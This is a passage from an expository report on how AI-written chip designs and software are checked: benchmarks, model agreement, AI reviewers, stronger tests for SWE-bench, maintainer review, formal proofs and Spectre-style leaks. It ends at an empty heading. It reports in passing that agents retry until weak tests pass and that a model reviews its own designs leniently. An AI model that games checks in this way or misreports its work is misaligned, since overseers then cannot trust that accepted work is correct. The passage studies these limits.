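Equivalence checking cannot detect an error in the reference design, and RTLLM may contain such an error. Its reference divider fails its own testbench, returning 6400 in hexadecimal for 123 divided by 123, where the testbench expects 1. Bhadra saw this in only one simulator, but if the reference is faulty, an equivalence check against it would reject every correct divider and accept a copy of the faulty one.

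The written task can also conflict with the check. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) identifies three such problems in VerilogEval, a widely used benchmark, and several more in another, ChipBench. In each, the prompt specifies one behaviour and the testbench checks for another, so a design can pass only by departing from the prompt. The paper's method proves that each design meets a formal version of the prompt, and none of its designs for these problems passed. Ordinary language models passed more of them.

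When a benchmark problem's specification and reference disagree, a higher pass rate is a bad sign, because the model may have seen the answers in training or guessed the mistake. A company in the same position has to find out whether its specification or its reference is right before using either as an oracle.

### Agreement between models

At the start of a project, a team may have no reference. In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between language models could help choose designs at that point. They took 78 tasks from CVDP, an NVIDIA benchmark, and asked four models from different developers for five designs each per task. They sorted the designs for each task into groups that behaved the same. If the largest group included at least one design from every model, they accepted that group. After they removed tasks with technical problems, 70 remained.

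One version of the experiment used simulation to group the designs. A language model wrote a testbench, and designs that gave the same outputs on it went into the same group. The designs stayed the same throughout, but the share of accepted groups that were correct depended heavily on which model wrote the testbench. It was 43% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash or gpt-oss-120b.

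The 43% figure makes the designs look worse than they were. Alvanaki and colleagues counted a group as correct only if every design in it passed CVDP's official tests. In one task, a Claude-written testbench put 16 correct designs in the same group as four wrong ones because none of its inputs told them apart. The whole group counted as wrong, although a design picked from it at random would have been correct 80% of the time.

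The other version put designs in the same group only if a formal tool had proved them equivalent. This removed the dependence on a testbench and gave these results:

| Models that had to agree | Tasks accepted | Correct | Share of all 70 tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 (95%) | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 (87%) | 33% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 (85%) | 49% |
| No agreement needed | 70 | 44 (63%) | 100% |

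With only 19 accepted tasks, the true rate for agreement between all four models could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%. So proof clearly did better than simulation with the worst testbenches, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats simulation with the best ones.

The tasks on which designs agree also tend to be easy ones, because separately written programs are most likely to fail together on hard tasks. Even so, on one task all four models produced equivalent designs that were wrong, so comparing the designs could not have revealed the error.

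The official CVDP tests decided which groups were correct, but the quality of those tests is unknown. Bhadra wanted to plant faults in CVDP's reference designs as well, but NVIDIA keeps those designs private so that models cannot train on them. As a result, outsiders cannot measure how many wrong designs the official tests accept.

Alvanaki and colleagues propose that designs with strong agreement skip the early checks, while the others go through the usual process. The proofs took a median of 16 minutes per task, much longer than compilation or a short simulation. The main saving would be the time an engineer would otherwise spend writing a trusted testbench. Somebody still has to write one for the 73% of tasks without full agreement.

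### AI reviewers as a stage

A language model can also read a design and its specification and judge whether they match. This takes seconds and needs no testbench, so it could be one of the early checks. Two sets of experiments in 2026 gave very different results on how well it works.

Alvanaki and colleagues had their four models judge the designs from the agreement experiment. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but only one was correct, and the reviewer saw one module at a time. The table includes all four reviewers from the first study and a selection from the second.

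| Study | Reviewer | Wrong designs accepted | Correct designs not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvanaki and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 20.2% | 39.5% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3% | 86.1% |
| | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.1% | 93.9% |
| Mahmud | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
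| | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

In Mahmud's study, 11 of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the wrong modules. Their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Across all 12 models, there were 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. In the other study, the two reviewers that accepted few wrong designs did so because they accepted almost no designs.

Newer models explain part of the difference, but the same model, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 1.8% of wrong designs in one study and 20.2% in the other. Differences in the designs probably explain much of that gap. Half of Mahmud's modules have 22 lines or fewer, and most come from VerilogEval, whose answers the models may have seen in training. CVDP's tasks tend to be larger. Ghorab and colleagues report an average of 71 lines for a related set of CVDP tasks and 17 for VerilogEval.

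How many wrong designs pass also depends on which model wrote them. Most of Mahmud's faulty modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are older and weaker than the models that wrote the CVDP designs. In the study by Alvanaki and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b accepted 8.1% of the wrong designs from Qwen 3 Coder but 37.1% of its own. Bias towards its own work can't fully explain this difference, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted wrong designs from gpt-oss-120b more often than those from any other model.

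Some apparent false acceptances may be errors in the tests. Mahmud inspected the pairs and found six in which the supposedly faulty module was logically correct and had failed because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the false acceptances before Mahmud removed them. Alvanaki and colleagues report no similar inspection of the CVDP results, so the false acceptance rates they report could be too high.

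I expect a reviewer on a real project to do worse than Mahmud's figures suggest, because real modules are longer and stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose 600 of 1,000 designs are correct and gpt-oss-120b reviews them all. It would accept 511 correct designs and 7 wrong ones at Mahmud's rates, but 363 correct designs and 81 wrong ones at the rates from the CVDP tasks.

Where the review comes in the sequence of checks determines which kind of error does more damage. If simulation and proof follow the review, they may still catch a wrong design that the reviewer accepts, but a correct design that the reviewer rejects is rewritten needlessly. Mahmud's conclusion that false rejection is the main obstacle fits this case. If the review replaces simulation and proof, no later check can catch a wrong design that the reviewer accepts.

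Mahmud read the false rejections and found that reviewers often misapplied Verilog's rules or added requirements that were not in the specification. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped some of the weaker models. Gemma 4 had labeled a module correct and then described its fault in the same answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it was asked to reason first and trace the logic. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same model did not help, because the verdict was the same every time on more than 90% of modules.

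A model can also flag a faulty module for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. In a repair loop, a wrong explanation could cause the next rewrite to change the wrong part of the code.

The study also shows a limit of mutation testing. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real AI-written fault and a planted one. In 504 reviews of each kind, the 12 reviewers missed the real fault 28 times (5.6%) and the planted one 9 times (1.8%). A single swapped operator may be easier to spot than a mistake in code that was written to look right. The experiment tested reviewers rather than testbenches, but it is a reason to include real AI-written faults when measuring either.

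### Bugs that a passing testbench misses

The testbenches in these benchmarks are mostly small. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) examines more mature ones from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The researchers used a language model to insert 564 single-line bugs into four of the chip's blocks. Of the altered designs, 241 passed every test.

Many of the 241 were duplicates, harmless changes, or bugs that the tests never triggered. After filtering, 68 remained that changed the block's outputs during the tests, but the tests still passed. For example, the testbench for a pulse generator skips any pulse whose length differs from the expected one, so a bug that changes the length prevents the comparison that should have caught it.

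The researchers ran each test once, with fixed random inputs, while OpenTitan normally repeats its tests with different ones. Those extra runs might catch some of the 68 bugs, so the result doesn't measure the share of bugs that would escape the real project's tests.

A language model looked for the bugs by reading the block's documentation and a record of its signals during the passing tests, without seeing the RTL. When the behaviour seemed to contradict the documentation, a second call to the model produced an assertion stating the requirement. A formal tool then checked whether the assertion held.

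An assertion can fail because the design is wrong or because the assertion itself is wrong. The researchers therefore counted an assertion as qualified only if the tool proved it on the original design, it failed on the altered design, and the situation it described could occur. The last condition excludes assertions that are true but check nothing, such as "if the counter exceeds 15, the alarm is on" for a counter that never exceeds 15.

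Of 167 assertions, 71 qualified, 86 were wrong because they also failed on the original design, and ten were inconclusive or proved nothing useful. The qualified assertions confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs. When the model worked from the documentation alone, without the record of signals, its assertions caught 11.

A project team would have a harder job because it has no bug-free original to compare with. When an assertion failed, an engineer would have to decide whether the design or the assertion was wrong, and in this experiment wrong assertions outnumbered qualified ones.

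Some of the assertions counted as wrong may have stated the requirement correctly. The model reported nine contradictions between the four original designs and their documentation, and the researchers confirmed all nine. According to the documentation for one block, disabling a channel resets it, but the RTL keeps the channel running until its pattern is complete. All 31 wrong assertions for that block came from this conflict. The researchers counted them as wrong because they used the existing RTL as the reference. If programmers rely on the documentation, these assertions correctly detected an error in the design.

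## Experiments with AI-written software: tests, review and proof

Several writers have proposed checking AI-written software in stages, much as chip designers check circuits. *The Verification Ladder* (Phoenix, 2025) sets out six stages for developers who work with AI agents.

| Stage | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Data of the wrong kind, missing fields | Wrong values and wrong business rules |
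| Validation while running | Malformed data from outside, such as an age of 900 | Wrong behaviour on well-formed data |
| Unit tests | Logic errors in one function | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Integration tests | Faults between components, wrong settings | Most of the states the system can be in |
| Property-based tests | Unexpected inputs that break a general rule | Inputs that the tool never generates |
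| Formal verification | Any input that breaks a stated property | Properties that nobody stated |

In a property-based test, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues present an AI agent that works out such rules itself. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages, so this stage can be useful even for mature code. The team still had to check the agent's findings by hand before reporting them.

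Phoenix estimates that the first three stages give 80% confidence, and that the last two add the remaining 20% at five times the cost. These numbers are not based on data, and Phoenix's chart reaches 80% only at the fourth stage.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London's computing department, recommends a similar mix of types, property-based tests and proofs for selected parts. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes checks for old business software rewritten by AI agents. These run from compilation and security scans through unit and integration tests to a comparison of the old and new systems on realistic data. In the final stage, both systems process the same live traffic, and no stage uses proof. The old system serves as the oracle, as the C model does in co-simulation, so a faithful rewrite would keep any fault the old system had.

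Later stages in chip design usually come closer to the real circuit. A software proof covers every input but normally uses a simplified model of the machine, while live traffic tests the real machine only on the inputs that arrive. Neither can replace the other, so ranking proof highest on a single scale of confidence is misleading.

### Accepted patches under stronger tests

The best evidence on the testing stages comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark checks the patch with tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same issue. They wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, not to tell every right patch from every wrong one.

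Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests and reran the patches that had passed. Their method has two parts:

1. A language model reads the issue and the developers' own patch and writes extra tests. A tool then finds code affected by the patch that no test reaches, and the model writes tests for it.
2. The model writes patches that are wrong but pass the benchmark's original tests. Three language models vote on whether each one really is wrong. The system then adds tests to reject the wrong patches that still get through.

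The second part is mutation testing with more realistic faults than a swapped operator. Together, the two parts strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The top 30 agents on the public leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones.

That percentage is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted, is higher. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. If every rejection by either set of tests was right, 6,143 patches were wrong and the original tests accepted 36% of them. The last column of the table gives this rate for the four leading agents, calculated the same way.

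| Agent | Passed original tests | Passed stronger tests | Wrong patches that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 35% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 36% |

The first agent fell to fifth place and the second took the lead. An earlier set of strengthened tests, UTBoost, had improved the tests for only ten tasks and lowered the leading agent's score by one percentage point, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers look for them. Harder tasks did not have better tests, as Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 46%.

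One task shows that such tests are useful but hard to judge. The task was to resolve an issue by changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, because the other program accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed a new one with a non-text password. These patches do behave differently from the developers' patch, but the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it does not mention non-text passwords. A developer could reasonably call the patches incomplete or the new test too strict.

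Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such studies, reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests. This shows that a language model easily writes tests for one solution instead of for the requirement, but we can't tell from it how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistaken.

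The original tests have the same weakness. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions. In its audit, OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks, on which models gave inconsistent results, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found tests that required a particular implementation and tests for requirements not stated in the issue. Because OpenAI picked suspicious tasks, the findings do not show how common these flaws are across the whole benchmark.

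*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed all the developers' tests. It attributes 36.4% of the certainly incorrect ones to faulty changes in behaviour beyond the original request. It also found issues too vague for an agent to work out what to build, the software equivalent of an incomplete chip specification.

### What maintainers would merge

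After a patch to an open-source project passes the tests, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the main code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how many patches maintainers reject at this stage. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

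The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the highest score a patch writer could expect and divides each model's merge rate by it. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without it, they merged between a third and a half of those patches.

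The adjustment makes a substantial difference but rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. Even so, the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate, which averaged 24 percentage points over all attempted tasks with the adjustment and 35 without it.

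Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue correctly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. In its report on the study, The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

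Only the patches rejected for functional errors or broken code count as false acceptances by the tests. Tests of behaviour cannot reject a patch for being verbose or ignoring a project's conventions, so some of METR's gap comes from a difference in what tests and maintainers check. Maintainers have good reason to care about quality because they will have to change the code later, but a program they reject for poor quality may still give correct answers.

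Several features of the study may have made the agents look worse than they would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the review, as a human developer normally would. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. However, METR told the maintainers not to demand new tests with each patch, although real projects often do, and this may have favored the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR warns that more recent ones might do better.

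METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. In this small sample, the tests rejected little good work but accepted a lot of work the maintainers did not want.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

In Yu and colleagues' method, the test writer could see the developers' correct patch, and that patch had to pass every new test. A team building something new has no correct patch to check its tests against, and often the same language model writes the program and its tests from the same request.

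*The Specification Spectrum* warns that a unit test will pass on broken code if the developer and the model both forget the same unusual case. A misreading has the same effect. One of Phoenix's sample tests describes a 10% discount for orders "over $100", while another requires the discount on an order of exactly $100. A model that reads "over $100" as "$100 or more" would write both the code and the test to give a $10 discount on a $100 order. The test would pass, and only the shop could say whether that order should get the discount.

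The hardware experiments only hint that a model can have the same blind spots when it checks a design as when it writes one. Some of FPGAgent's logic mistakes passed its own tests, and gpt-oss-120b reviewed its own designs leniently, but either result could have another cause.

A direct experiment would take faulty programs written by one model and count how many of the faults that model's tests miss and how many another model's tests miss. It would also need tests written by people, because two models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Until someone has measured this for the models a team uses, passing tests written by the same model that wrote the program is weak evidence about anything the request left unclear.

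### The argument that AI makes proof affordable

A proof avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, but until recently it took far too much work for ordinary software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small version of the program at the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Proving that the code meets its specification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof per line of code.

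Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that such proofs are rare because, for most systems, they cost more than the expected cost of the bugs they would remove. Language models can change this because they can write proofs. They tend to produce plausible nonsense, but this does little harm here because a small program, the proof checker, rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. Kleppmann adds that AI increases the need for proof, because people cannot review all the code it writes. He expects that developers will eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they do not read the machine code that a compiler produces.

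When an AI model can retry until its code passes ordinary tests, many wrong programs for hard tasks end up being accepted. A sound proof checker practically never accepts a program that violates the property it checks, so even unlimited retries will not get such a program through. An accepted program can still violate a requirement missing from the specification.

Early results gave only limited support to the prediction. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* followed OpenAI and Anthropic models up to April 2026 on 20 small tasks and found that pass rates were 75 to 95 percentage points higher for tests than for proof. Much of that gap may come from models writing correct code that they could not prove correct. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists what models still struggled with, including breaking a proof into parts,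 finding invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a run) and repairing proofs after a change.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) provided much stronger evidence for Kleppmann's claim. It describes a project with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use.

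The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic restated the expected outcome of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a language for formal proofs. Rocq's checker then accepted or rejected each proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof.

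EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that a proof for one such test program establishes that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data) or a failed assertion. No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

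The guarantee holds within a model of the computer, in which the program runs as a single thread (doing one thing at a time), has all its code in one file and uses a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It also depends on Linux behaving as the model assumes. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover faults from multithreading, linking to separate library files or misbehaving hardware. Most computers use x86 or Arm processors, which run a different translation of the same source code, so a proof about the RISC-V version does not directly apply to them. An application may also call parts of a library that the fuzz test does not run.

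The proof work was useful despite these limits. While doing it, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (a memory-safety error) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Even if all fifteen people named on Anthropic's post had worked on it full time for a month, the total would be little more than one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4, though the two projects proved different things.

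| Project | What the proof establishes | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel's code does what its specification says | 20 person-years |
| Fee rules of a blockchain | Every accepted transaction can pay at least its fees, in a model of the design | 4 person-weeks |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | A few weeks |

The blockchain figure comes from Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* and dates from July 2025, when AI agents gave much less help with proofs. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel computes, which is a far stronger property than the absence of crashes. A decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy a no-crash property, unless the fuzz test also checked the contents. The effort needed for proofs has fallen, but by less than dividing 20 person-years by a few weeks would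 suggest.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which such proofs leave out. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks the often unwritten rules for how a program should work, and it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For some code, the October project did more than rule out crashes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format.

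### A proved sort that loses numbers

Even a proof about a program's output can leave room for wrong answers. Suppose a language model writes this routine to sort a list of whole numbers:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if not result or x >= result[-1]:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The routine keeps a number only if it is at least as large as the last one it kept. With the list 3, 1, 2, 5, it does this:

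| Next number | Last number kept | Action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | keep | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | drop | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | drop | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | keep | 3, 5 |

Suppose the specification requires the output to be in order, meaning that no number in the result may be larger than the one after it. A short proof shows that the routine meets this requirement for inputs of any length. The result starts empty, and an empty list is in order. At each step, the routine either leaves the result alone or adds a number no smaller than the last, so the list stays in order. A proof checker would rightly accept this proof, although the routine has lost two of the four numbers.

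*The Specification Spectrum* contains a property-based test for sorting that checks only this rule. The faulty routine would pass it on every list the tool generated, but would fail the two simple unit tests printed just above it, one of which expects 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3. Here the supposedly weaker stage catches an error that the two later stages miss, because a unit test compares the whole answer with a correct one. A team that deleted its unit tests after obtaining the proof would lose the only check that caught the error.

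Phoenix's version of the test also requires the output to have the same length as the input. That catches the dropped numbers, but an output of 3, 3, 3, 3 would still have the right length and be in order. Phoenix therefore adds a third rule, that the output must contain the same elements as the input. A complete specification requires the output to be in order and to contain every value as often as the input does. For whole numbers, only one list meets both requirements, so a routine proved to meet them cannot return a wrong answer.

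Few programs have such a compact specification. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move from writing proofs to stating the right properties, but considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that a complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Both can be right, since Kleppmann compares the specification with a proof and the paper compares it with the application. If AI writes the code and the proof, most of the work left for people is writing the specification.

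### Specifications written by language models

Kleppmann suggests AI could help with that work too, by translating between ordinary and formal language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are less confident. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if customers still need experts, but they support their argument with other people's experiments.

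In one case, a language model had to translate a deliberately false step of algebra into formal language: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct result is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The researchers on the OpenTitan chip had guarded against this kind of error by checking that the situation each assertion described could occur.

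In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Of these, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% matched the original meaning, so about a third of those that compiled stated something else. Tolmach and Klaus also cite work on specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. The failures included leaving out assumptions about the input, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

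A model can also describe a different program from the one it was given. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the one from a well-known paper on the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models in that study, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. A proof based on one of them might be valid but not apply to the actual software.

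Tolmach and Klaus recommend deriving the formal model from the code with a mechanical translator, ideally one proved correct. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, much as co-simulation compares a circuit with its C model. Anthropic's project used a check of this kind for an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language. Claude had proved that the interpreter met a formal description of Python's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results agreed with those of the standard version of Python 99.95% of the time on more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

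### Bugs outside the proof

Verified software can also fail in the parts that its proof assumes are correct. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that merely copied the data, but the project also includes proofs of other properties of the compression.

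For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a theorem. This code uses the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program try to allocate more memory than the computer has and crash.

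The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read in far more, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The proofs about lean-zip were valid, but they assumed a correct runtime.

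An earlier study using the fuzzer CSmith found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Both cases support using proof where it is practical, and they show that the remaining tests should target code without theorems and the shared foundations. The Lean bug affected every version of the language up to April 2026, so any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read could have had the same flaw, even if its own proofs were complete.

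## Security flaws that pass functional checks, in chips and in code

The bug in the Lean runtime has no effect until someone asks the program to read an extremely large amount of data. Ordinary users have no reason to do that, but an attacker can do it deliberately. This is why security is hard to test. A functional test checks whether a design meets its specification on a sample of the inputs its designers expect. A secure design must also do nothing else that an attacker could exploit, whatever input the attacker supplies. This includes effects such as timing, which the specification may not cover.

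Engineers inspect a finished chip through its debug port, which can be locked with a password. Suppose the password has 32 bits but the circuit compares only 31 of them. The lock passes any normal test, because the right password opens it and every wrong one fails except the one that differs only in the ignored bit. A tester who tried a million random passwords would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting that one, but a tester who thought of changing each bit of the right password in turn would need at most 32 attempts. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues planted this bug in a test chip, and none of the teams looking for bugs there found it (*HardFails*, 2019).

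The lock at least gives a wrong answer to one input. Some flaws involve no wrong answer at all.

### Spectre: correct results and a trace in the cache

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described a family of attacks on speculative execution, a method that fast processors use to save time. While a processor waits for a value from main memory, which can take hundreds of clock cycles, it guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work. If the guess was wrong, it restores its registers to their earlier state and continues as if the extra work had never happened.

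The extra work still affects the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a program has a list of 16 public numbers. It checks that a requested position is within the list, reads the number there, and uses it to pick one of 256 entries in a table. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed. The attacker then requests position 1,000, far outside the list, where the program keeps a secret byte with the value 83.

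| Step | What the program's results show | What the cache holds |
|---|---|---|
| The processor waits for the length of the list and guesses that the check will succeed | Nothing yet | No trace of the request |
| It reads the secret byte, 83, and then entry 83 of the table | Nothing yet | A copy of entry 83 |
| The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards its work | A refused request, as specified | Still a copy of entry 83 |
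| The attacker times a read of each table entry | Correct values every time | Entry 83 responds fastest, which reveals the secret |

Kocher and colleagues made such attacks work on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone processors. Designers knew that processors often speculated wrongly, but had assumed this was harmless because the processor undoes the results.

Comparing the processor with a reference model cannot expose the leak. As Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of hardware fuzzing, these models track the state a programmer can see and leave out the processor's inner workings. In the example, both the model and the processor block the request, so their results match. Engineers could add a cache and speculation to the model, but it would then leave the same trace as the processor, and the comparison would still show no difference.

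Testing at a more faithful stage does not catch these leaks either. RTL simulation includes the cache, an emulator runs the same design for billions of cycles, and first silicon leaks real secrets, yet at every stage the outputs match the expected ones. Equivalence checking would confirm that the netlist leaks exactly as the RTL does. Murali and colleagues describe such leaks as legitimate design choices that become vulnerabilities when someone exploits them, so a comparison with the intended design cannot find them, because it detects only departures from that design.

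### Comparing two runs with different secrets

To find the leak, engineers have to run the same program twice on the design with different secrets and check whether an attacker could tell the runs apart. Some differences are unavoidable, so they first need to specify what each instruction is allowed to reveal. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) formalizes this idea.

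Let C(s) be the record of everything the contract allows a run to reveal when it starts in state s, and let A(s) be what the attacker observes, clock cycle by clock cycle. A processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and t whose caches and other hidden parts are the same,

C(s) = C(t) implies A(s) = A(t).

Reineke's example processor takes 32 cycles for a division, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one. Consider these two runs:

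| Run | Number divided | Divisor | Result | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 1 | 84 | 1 |
| Second | 84 | 42 | 2 | 32 |

A processor may take different amounts of time to divide the same number by two different divisors. Both results are correct, so a functional check passes. A security check instead compares the processor with a contract that lists what each instruction may reveal. If the contract allows a division to reveal only the number being divided, the processor violates it, because the timing also depends on the divisor. If the contract allows the divisor to leak too, the processor satisfies it, and programmers know not to divide by a secret. To catch Spectre, the contract must also cover instructions that the processor runs speculatively, before it knows whether they are needed. If the contract forbids speculative reads past the end of a list from leaking data, the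 processor violates it when two different secret bytes leave different entries in the cache.

This divides responsibility between hardware and software. If the processor satisfies the contract, and the contract's record of a program does not depend on any secret, the program does not leak secrets to that attacker. Neither condition is enough alone. Reineke's example is a program that waits one second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false. This program leaks the secret on any reasonable processor.

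In 2018, Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets, the published descriptions of what a processor's instructions do, to specify what information a processor may leak. Progress has been partial. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, and similar guarantees have been proposed for RISC-V, an open instruction set. But according to Reineke, these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and turning them into exact contracts is an open research problem.

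### What 54 teams and two formal tools missed

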